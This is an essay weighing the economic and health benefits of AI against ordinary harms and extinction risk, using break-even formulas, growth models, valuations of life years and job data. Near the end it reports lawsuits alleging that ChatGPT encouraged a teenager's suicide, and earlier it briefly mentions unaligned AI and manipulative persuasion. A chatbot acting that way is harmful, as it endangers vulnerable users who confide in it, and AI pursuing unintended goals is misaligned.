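# Do the benefits of AI development outweigh its risks, and could high-tech progress be a net moral harm?

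## The question and how the sum is set up

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as reading medical scans or writing software. AI developers expect the technology to raise output greatly, speed up science and lengthen lives. The technology also puts people out of work and makes some crimes easier, and many researchers think advanced AI has a real chance of killing everyone or leaving humanity permanently powerless. Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the gains against the dangers. Their answers differ widely, even among some who agree about what the technology will do.

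The benefits and risks of AI are hard to weigh because a large intended gain comes with a small or moderate chance of human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the median respondent in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something like it at 5 percent, or 10 percent under one wording of the question. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told Dave Gilson (2026) that even a 1 percent chance would justify action on an economically large scale. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, compares such a technology to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. Whether to open the bridge depends on how much time it saves, how likely it is to collapse, and how much longer the people crossing it would otherwise live.

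### What goes into the sum

A first-order benefit is a gain that people develop a technology to produce, such as a cancer drug that an AI system helps design. A side effect is any other consequence, either unintended or affecting people outside the transaction, as when translation software puts a translator out of work. Even human extinction would be a side effect of AI in this sense, since no developer is aiming at it.

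The most serious worries concern general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that could replace the whole staff of an accounting firm, including the partners, and then do the same at a law firm or a laboratory. Unaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The standard example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips that turns the world into raw material for them. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Examples include a pandemic with no survivors and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

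All of these effects need to be compared with a baseline, which is what would happen without the development being judged, including the risks that would remain. Regulators use the same idea. The Mercatus Center's *Baselines* defines a baseline as a realistic picture of the world without a given regulation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) notes that US guidance, in both its 2003 version and the revisions proposed at the time, encourages agencies to forecast that world and allow for changes in the market. The baseline for AI therefore includes the changes that would happen without it. If chemists would have found the same cancer drug five years later without AI, the benefit of AI is having the drug five years earlier.

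In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) stresses that no risk-free baseline exists, because without superintelligence (by which he means AI at or beyond the level of general AI) 170,000 people a day would keep dying and humanity would still face some risk of extinction from other causes.

The last ingredient is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. With that, the whole question fits on one line:

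net value = B − (q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …) − p × (V + B)

B is the gain from AI if all goes well. Each h is an ordinary harm, such as a profession's lost wages, and each q is the probability of that harm. V, the baseline, is the value of the future without AI. p is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It multiplies V + B because a catastrophe would destroy both the future people would have had without AI and whatever AI would have added to it. A convenient unit for V, B and each h is a year of present welfare, meaning the wellbeing that everyone alive enjoys in one year at today's level.

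The Australian Treasury lecture gives the economists' version of the value of the future:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

The integral runs from now to infinity. cₜ is consumption at time t, u converts consumption into wellbeing, ρ is a discount rate and E is expected value. The unusual term is Sₜ, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war or a depression lowers u(cₜ) for some years, and then recovery begins. Extinction sets Sₜ to 0 permanently, so every later year adds nothing to the total, however prosperous it would have been. That is why extinction has its own term instead of being counted as the largest ordinary harm.

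### The break-even risk

Leave the ordinary harms aside for a moment. Holding back is worth V. Going ahead is worth V + B with probability 1 − p, and nothing with probability p. The break-even risk, p*, is the probability of catastrophe at which the two have equal expected value:

(1 − p*) × (V + B) = V, and therefore p* = B / (V + B)

If B is worth 50 years of present welfare and V is worth 100, p* is 50/150, or 33 percent. If V is worth 10,000 years, p* falls to 50/10,050, or about 0.5 percent, even though the AI and the gain are the same. So a person who would accept a one-in-four risk from AI and a person who would refuse a one-in-a-hundred risk may disagree only about how much there is to lose.

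Ordinary harms have a fairly small effect on this result. If they cancel an expected 10 of the 50 years, p* falls from 33 to 27 percent in the short future and from 0.5 to 0.4 percent in the long one. They would settle the question on their own only if they cancelled nearly all of B.

Valuing catastrophe at zero is also an assumption. People who survived in a permanently diminished world might still have lives worth something. But Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, allows for "some hell scenario" worse than extinction, and grants that it could make sense to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid one. Such an outcome would need a negative value, which would lower p*.

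Most of the disagreement is over V, which is partly a forecast and partly a moral choice. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Extinction next year would then be a terrible harm to the eight billion people alive, but no harm to a child who would otherwise have been born in 2300. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts, so the loss of that child's life belongs in the sum. Bostrom, who takes the person-affecting view when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. With V at 40 and B still at 50, p* is 56 percent. On an impersonal view, 10,000 years may be far too low a figure for V, since the people yet to live could number in the trillions, according to the Australian Treasury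 lecture.

A discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits and harms get less weight, can shrink the value of that long future again. *Discounting* (2026), guidance for public projects from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, set the standard rate at 3.5 percent, at which a benefit 20 years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. The University of York (2026) reports that the government has since lowered the headline rate to 3 percent, as Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. At a constant 3 percent, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth about 33 years of present welfare (1 divided by 0.03), and so is the 10,000-year future. If B stayed at 50, p* would rise from 0.5 to 60 percent, but discounting would also shrink any gains in B that arrive late.

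Extinction probably should not be discounted in this way. HM Treasury built its 3.5 percent rate from three parts: 2 percentage points because people in the future will probably be richer, 0.5 for impatience and 1 for catastrophic risk. The first part makes sense for money, which matters less to richer people, but an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. The guidance therefore used 1.5 percent for effects on health and life. The allowance for catastrophic risk would also count some of the danger twice in a sum that already includes the probability of catastrophe.

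At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, compounding makes one life today outweigh 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, as the Australian Treasury lecture points out. For effects more than about 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit analysis of welfare instead of a set rate.

### When AI removes other dangers

So far V has been a single number, which leaves out the dangers of a future without AI. Those dangers differ in kind. A state risk builds up with the time spent in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen in. A transition risk, or step risk, is one that humanity incurs once, by moving to a new level of technology, however fast it moves. Unaligned AI is perhaps the clearest case. In the sum, p is a transition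 risk, while much of the baseline danger is state risk that accumulates as long as nothing removes it.

Powerful AI might remove some of it, for instance by designing vaccines against engineered viruses. Let r be the probability that something other than AI destroys the future, and let V now stand for the value of the future without AI if nothing does. Holding back is then worth only (1 − r) × V. If successful AI would remove the whole of r, the break-even risk becomes:

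p* = (B + rV) / (V + B)

For a value of r, one can turn to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates the Australian Treasury lecture cites. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about 17 percent, with unaligned AI accounting for about 10 points and engineered pandemics for about 3. That leaves roughly 7 percent for everything except AI. With B still at 50 years, the thresholds are these:

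| V, in years of present welfare | p* if AI leaves other dangers as they are and r is zero | p* if AI removes a 7% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 7.0% |

(The right-hand column treats the 7 percent as if it struck at the outset, which overstates its effect when V is as short as a century.)

As V grows, the 50 years of benefits matter less and p* approaches r. For anyone who thinks the future is vast, the cures and extra output are almost negligible, and the answer depends mainly on whether AI raises or lowers the total chance of catastrophe.

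That is hard to find out, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the 10,000-year row, if AI removes all of the other risk, the surveyed researchers' median of 5 percent is under the threshold of 7.5 percent, and going ahead comes out better. If AI removes only half of the other risk, the threshold drops to about 4 percent and holding back comes out better. If AI adds half a percentage point to the other risk, nothing is left of B, and no probability of misalignment is low enough to justify going ahead. This last case is plausible, since the Australian Treasury lecture cites research arguing that AI can lower the barriers to making biological weapons.

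Unlike the probabilities insurers use, none of these is based on long records. Insurers have such records for house fires, which have a yearly chance of about 1 in 300 according to the same lecture, but none exist for human extinction. Giving up on cost–benefit analysis would still, according to the lecture, throw away a disciplined way of thinking about the loss. That seems right, provided that nobody mistakes the result for a measurement. The formula is more useful for finding out which assumption a person's conclusion depends on.

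### Four questions that people run together

Bostrom's 2014 talk uses nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, as an example of a practical conclusion that keeps reversing as one thinks harder. The first argument is that people should fund it because it promises better medicine and clean energy. The second is that they should not, because it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction. The third favors funding again, because somebody will develop it sooner or later and it is better that responsible people do. The fourth opposes funding because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only bring the danger forward and leave less time to prepare. The chain continues from there. Much of the reversing happens because the question changes along the way, which is also common in arguments about AI.

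The break-even formula addresses whether humanity should ever build general AI, and it assumes that never building it is an option. In the talk, Bostrom works with the conjecture that, unless civilization collapses, people will eventually develop every generally useful technology that is possible. If that conjecture is true, V as defined above describes a future nobody can choose.

A person can favour developing AI eventually while opposing it this decade. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut p from 5 to 4 percent. With V at 10,000 years, that reduction is worth about 100 years of present welfare. But waiting would also mean ten years of forgone benefits and ten more years of state risk. If Ord's remaining 7 percent is spread evenly over the century and AI would have removed all of it, the extra decade of risk is an expected loss of about 70 years of present welfare. The gains and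 losses from waiting are therefore close, and we can see this without comparing either value of p with p*.

One person's or firm's contribution has to be measured against a different baseline, one that includes everyone else's AI. If the world will build general AI regardless, at a 10 percent risk, and a careful company could lower that to 9.9 percent by joining in, then with the same V its entry is worth about 10 years of present welfare. This holds even though 10 percent is far above the threshold and the world would do better to stop. In Gilson's article, Jones describes AI companies reasoning this way, that whatever happens will happen and perhaps they are safer than the others. He calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's self-interested choice leaves all of them worse off. The companies cannot all be safer than the others, and one that speeds up the race by entering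 it may raise the risk above 10 percent.

Technology as a whole has the hardest baseline of the four to define, because nobody can say with much confidence what the world would look like without further progress. A verdict on general AI does not settle whether technology as a whole is good, just as the danger of nuclear weapons does not settle whether antibiotics were worth having. Jones has modelled how much extinction risk economic growth is worth, and Ord has asked whether faster progress also brings humanity's end closer. Bostrom said in 2014 that it was very difficult to tell whether more economic growth was good or bad. His example was a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list and saves everyone a little time. If the main effect is to bring AI slightly closer, the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation.

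How troubling that should be depends on whether people can steer technological progress. Bostrom's own proposal is differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If that is feasible, nobody has to accept or reject progress as a whole. To the extent that it is not, the value of the mailing list depends on the value of everything it speeds up.

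## What AI is expected to give, and how it is valued

The break-even examples used 50 years of present welfare as a placeholder for B, the gain from AI if all goes well. Its actual value depends on how much AI adds to health, scientific knowledge and economic output, and forecasters disagree about all three. Some expect economic growth to stay close to its present rate for decades, while others expect it to explode within ten years.

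### What AI had delivered by late 2026

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the benchmark as measuring both accuracy and the resources spent. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of the cases correctly. Generalist physicians diagnosed 22 percent correctly unaided and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

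The design favored the system in some respects. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) points out that the doctors worked alone, whereas hospitals usually hand cases this hard to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft left out of the comparison. The test was also a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. In an earlier paper in *Science*, which included real emergency cases, OpenAI's o1 model also outperformed physicians. Even so, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models only as an aid to doctors until prospective trials confirm the result. A gap as wide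 as Microsoft's would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but nobody yet knows how many years of life it would add.

Much of the wider literature on AI and health contains no measurements. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies from 2010 to 2024. Of the health studies, 51 percent expected mainly good effects, but 66 percent were conceptual.

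AI's clearest scientific results are in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI model. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

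The economic evidence is harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 percent higher than a year before, which is above the figure first published in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. AI may explain part of the improvement, but the faster growth began about three years before large language models came into wide use, and output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker.

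The baseline is a problem here too, because we don't know how fast incomes would grow without AI. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones noted that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines and computers. One explanation is that those inventions kept growth from slowing down. If AI is the next in the series, its benefit is to prevent a slowdown, and we would see an ordinary-looking growth rate of 2.4 percent.

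Measures of economic output also miss some of what people gain. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of an abundant digital good can fall toward zero while its benefit remains immense. A free and correct second opinion on a lump may save the patient's life, but it adds almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

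### Why forecasts differ so widely

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He imagined millions of AI systems working as researchers, a "country of geniuses" that would design and direct experiments as well as analyze the data.

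In the same year, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Task-based estimates like this multiply the share of the economy's work that AI will take over by the average saving on that work. If AI took over 5 percent of all work within ten years and saved 15 percent of its cost, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent, or less than 0.1 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year, which compounds to about 7 percent over the decade.

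Acemoglu estimated the gains from making existing work cheaper, while Amodei wrote about a time when AI carries out research and each discovery can speed up the next. They could both be right, Acemoglu about the 2020s and Amodei about the period after general AI. The harder disagreement is over how much even very capable AI could do while other parts of the economy stay slow.

Economists call those slow parts weak links. Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do some part of the economy's work in unlimited amounts at no cost. Let s be that work's share of GDP. Let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how easily plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Output is then multiplied by

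(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Free and unlimited thinking makes the economy only 19 percent larger if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, because people still have to do work such as laying pipes and nursing the sick. If σ is 0.75, output more than triples. Jones and Tonetti favor a low value partly because a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Still, σ for tasks that AI has only begun to take over is partly a guess, and the forecast depends heavily on it.

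The table also holds research fixed. Once AI automates research, more output funds more research, which leads to more automation and more output. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a number, Φ. If output grows by 1 percent, the research it funds eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. They estimate that Φ is 0.95 if automation continues at its historical pace across US business, and incomes in 2060 are then only 13 percent above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, Φ is 2.06 and growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In that case, the model has incomes becoming infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

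Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when, a method they call heroic. Their minimum estimate is that machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this falls to 0.1 points if ChatGPT's automation rates are halved.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which explosive growth arrives much sooner. In the model, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, so better software leads to better chips, which in turn improve software. Full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation elsewhere, produces a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy could reach that point, since land and energy would run short,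 so the result is best read as growth far beyond anything on record. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

The main dispute is therefore about speed, since Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once the last weak links are gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones expects. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research itself imposes a different limit, because a million AI researchers help only if their work divides into useful pieces that they can do at the same time and then recombine. It still treats a technological explosion as the probable result of automated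 research.

Adoption also takes time. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading two decades after they first finished a desert race in 2005. Firms have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology. Ruan cites a finding by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that workers took up chatbots quickly but that earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first years.

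The mathematical proofs support the faster forecasts, at least for research that requires only thought. They are weaker evidence about medicine. Cleverer designers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, and Amodei allowed for such delays by predicting a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. Progress will probably continue to come first in mathematics and software, with cures some time later.

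Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. An economy needs nearly all of its links to improve before it grows much faster, whereas an attacker needs to break only one, such as the financial system.

### Putting a price on a year of life

To weigh economic gains against deaths, economists start with how much people already pay to avoid small risks of dying. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death. Their value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, the figure Jones uses in the talk. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than the US produces per person in a year.

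The method does not measure what a particular person's life is worth. It also becomes unreliable when the risk is large, because few people could pay $5 million to escape a 50 percent chance of death, however much they wanted to live.

If a life with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. That is nearly three times annual US output per person, which is roughly $90,000. The figure is plausible because a person's last $1,000 of spending buys small comforts, and most people would give up many of those for another year alive.

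Health economists also need to measure illness. One quality-adjusted life year is a year in full health. A year with a painful condition might count as 0.7, and death counts as zero. Curing that condition for ten years yields 3 quality-adjusted years (10 × 0.3), the same as three extra years in full health. The scale lets a government compare a painkiller with a cancer drug. It also gives a lower value to prolonging the life of someone with an incurable disability, which many people find unjust.

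Suppose AI could give an American with 40 years to live one of two benefits. The first is an average share of the 19 percent rise in output from automating all cognitive work, which comes to about $17,100 a year, or $684,000 over 40 years. The second is medicine that adds five healthy years, worth $1.25 million. It would take only 2.7 extra healthy years to match the income. If both gains are discounted at 1.5 percent a year, the British rate for health, and the value of a life year is recalculated to match, the break-even point rises only to about 2.8 years.

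One healthy year for everyone is worth about one year of present welfare, so the rise in output adds 2.7 years to B. With V at 40 years, Bostrom's figure for people now alive, the break-even risk is about 6 percent, compared with 56 percent when B was 50. If AI also delivers the five healthy years, the break-even risk rises to about 16 percent. Reaching a B of 50 would take decades of extra healthy life or the kind of growth that Davidson and colleagues simulate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, likewise suggests that better health may matter more than growth.

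The dollar figures are uncertain. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a 0.3 percent risk of death from Covid. With GDP at $90,000 per person, that is $3,600 each, or only $1.2 million per life. This is below the usual value of a statistical life partly because Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose. The value of a statistical life also rises with income, so using each country's own figure would value a year of life in Norway far above one in Malawi. For a technology that puts everybody at risk, counting years of life is fairer than counting dollars.

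### Whether narrow AI would be enough

Perhaps humanity could have most of these benefits without building general AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, but it can still achieve a lot. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem central to biology, though it cannot plan or run a company. If narrow systems can find drugs, read scans and drive trucks, the benefit of general AI is only what it can add beyond that.

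In the earlier example, V was 100 years, B was 50 and the break-even risk was 33 percent. If narrow AI could supply 40 of those 50 years, they would belong to the future without general AI. V would then rise to 140, B would fall to 10, and the break-even risk would drop to about 7 percent.

The slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios supports this position. In it, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether machines eventually do all work or people keep 3 percent of it forever. General AI on its own also couldn't do physical work until robots improved, so its immediate effect on output might be close to the 19 percent in the table.

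But weak links are also the best reason to think that narrow AI would fall short. With σ at 0.3, output rises less than fourfold even when machines do 95 percent of all work, because the remaining 5 percent holds back the rest. A tool that speeds up one step of drug discovery leaves the other steps as slow as before. Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can take over nearly everything a biologist does, including deciding what to try next. Dozens of separate tools might do the same work, but people would still have to connect them and would become the bottleneck.

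Most of the successes of 2026 did not come from narrow AI either. MAI-DxO got its best results with OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from stronger models rather than from Microsoft's panel of agents, according to Сизов. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software. Such models are hardly narrow, even where they fall short of general AI, so a policy of building only narrow tools would have ruled them out. Stopping at today's models would keep what they can already do and mainly give up the faster research that stronger ones might bring.

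How much that is worth depends on which forecast is right. People now alive would lose little by stopping there if Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario is more accurate, but they would lose most of B if Davidson and colleagues are closer. But in that faster case, keeping AI narrow offers little protection. The simulated explosion begins with AI that does only software research, and Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering alone to break into a virology lab.

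## Side effects short of catastrophe

In the formula for net value, each ordinary harm is a probability multiplied by a size, qh. The size depends on how many people the harm affects, how badly and for how long, and only the part that AI causes belongs in the sum. Suppose a harm reaches a share n of the population and costs each of those people a fraction s of their wellbeing for d years. If AI is responsible for a share a of it, the expected cost in years of present welfare is

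q × a × n × s × d

If there is a 50 percent chance that a tenth of all people lose a fifth of their wellbeing for ten years, and AI is responsible for half of that, the expected loss attributable to AI is 0.05 years of present welfare, or about 18 days. If nobody can reverse the harm and it lasts 40 years, the expected loss rises to 73 days.

Who bears the harm also matters, because losing a given sum hurts a poor person more than a rich one. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, a worker whose income falls from $40,000 to $30,000 loses as much wellbeing as a person on $200,000 would gain from a raise of about $67,000. So AI could cut the worker's income by $10,000, raise the richer person's by $50,000, and still lower total welfare.

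### Output that makes people worse off

GDP counts whatever people pay for, including things they would be better off without. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the source of the low productivity forecast, considers what would happen if AI created more activity of this kind, such as manipulative advertising, addictive social media, and spending by hackers and the companies defending against them. In its illustrative figures, GDP rises by 2 percent while welfare falls by 0.72 percent.

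The second figure relies on an experiment with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023). On average, the students wanted about $53 to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students at their university kept using it. But they would have paid about $19 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. Each student uses the app because the others do, and most would prefer that nobody did. If every $53 of such output reduces welfare by $19, then output worth 2 percent of GDP reduces welfare by the equivalent of 2 × 19/53, or 0.72 percent of GDP.

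At the values used earlier ($90,000 of output per person and $250,000 per year of life), an extra 2 percent of ordinary output over 40 years would add 0.29 years of present welfare to B, while Acemoglu's version would subtract 0.10 years.

*contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect bad new tasks to outweigh good ones. This is a fair objection to the 0.72 percent figure, which extends a result about two apps to a whole class of future products. But it doesn't refute the accounting point that a rise in GDP is evidence of a benefit only if people are buying things that leave them better off.

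### Work

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll records of ADP, which pays the staff of many American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do.

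Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even the most exposed group grew by 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

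Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, since departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Before adjustments, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed groups is 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to a statistically insignificant 8 after further adjusting for interest rates and remote work. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be why AI affects these occupations more, if language models are best at what colleges teach. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko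 and Millet (2026) point out that job openings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, and argue that the later fall in employment was the delayed result of that hiring slump.

But a slump that began in 2022 doesn't easily explain why the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later. AI probably accounts for some of it, but nobody has yet measured how much.

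French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in exposed occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. Departures of young people from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

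In Canada, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. In a study for Statistics Canada, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) could not tell whether recent trends came from AI or from other causes, such as the aftermath of the pandemic and trade tensions with the United States.

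So far the total harm looks small. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of workers, and 57 percent of them were in the jobs more exposed to AI, so the shortfall is about 1 percent of all workers. If AI caused all of it, and each missing worker lost a fifth of their wellbeing for five years, the average loss across all workers would be 0.01 years of present welfare, or about four days.

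A fifth may be too low for some of them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists poorer health, lower self-esteem and higher rates of divorce and suicide among the effects of losing a job. It also compares automation risk with job satisfaction in 417 occupations. Based on estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were less satisfying. Based on estimates from 2023, that relationship weakens or even reverses, and teachers and therapists are now among those exposed.

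None of these studies can show what general AI would do. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, notes that few firms have adopted AI in depth and that it is too early to determine even its current total effect. If machines could do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply than people, n would no longer be 1 percent.

### Persuasion, harm to users and misuse

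The effects of AI persuasion are harder to weigh than the effects on jobs. O'Neill and colleagues list automated persuasion among AI's risks to society, alongside the erosion of democratic government. Persuasion does harm when whoever controls the system uses it to deceive people, or to push millions of them in one direction without telling them. A chatbot that persuades people to give to a good charity does no harm. Even a small effect could decide a close election. If AI moved 1% of voters from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by 2 percentage points.

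The evidence on harm to users consists largely of allegations. Several families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT. In the best-known case, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that the chatbot encouraged their son and that the company's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

Even if a court accepted every allegation, the lawsuits would not show how often chatbots lead people to harm themselves. More than a billion people use AI, and some of them would have harmed themselves anyway. Chatbots may also have talked others out of it, and those people do not appear in lawsuits. Calculating the net effect requires knowing how many deaths chatbots cause and how many they prevent, and neither number is known.

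Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots caused a net 10,000 deaths a year, each costing 50 years of life. Over 40 years that is 20 million years of life, or about 22 hours for each of 8 billion people. The arithmetic is correct, but many people will still feel that something has gone wrong when 400,000 deaths amount to less than a day per person. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, defends that reaction and prefers an approach in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Under this approach, if a company knowingly endangers a child, cheaper medicine for other people does not settle whether the company acted acceptably. One can accept this and still use the calculation for decisions about AI as a whole, where some people will die under every option, including delay.

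AI can raise q through misuse, because it gives more people the ability to do damage. If one person in a million would carry out a serious attack, and AI raises the number who could from 10,000 to 10 million, the expected number of people both willing and able rises from 0.01 to 10. The real figures are unknown, but this is how a tool that helps nearly everybody can still be dangerous.

Cyberattacks and biological attacks differ mainly in how far people can undo the damage. A company can restore its files from backups and repair the flaw, and its engineers can use the same AI to look for flaws first. Human bodies can't be repaired as quickly, and vaccines take months to make and distribute. An engineered pandemic could also be large enough to count among the existential catastrophes included in p.

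### Power and energy

AI may also shift power toward the people who own it. O'Neill and colleagues describe an industry in which a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value, while workers in insecure jobs in poorer countries label the data. They argue that redistributing income would not be enough, since the owners of the systems would keep the wealth and the influence that comes with it. Government payments would not give recipients a say in what the machines are used for. The ability to strike gives workers some leverage over employers and governments, which they would lose if machines did their jobs.

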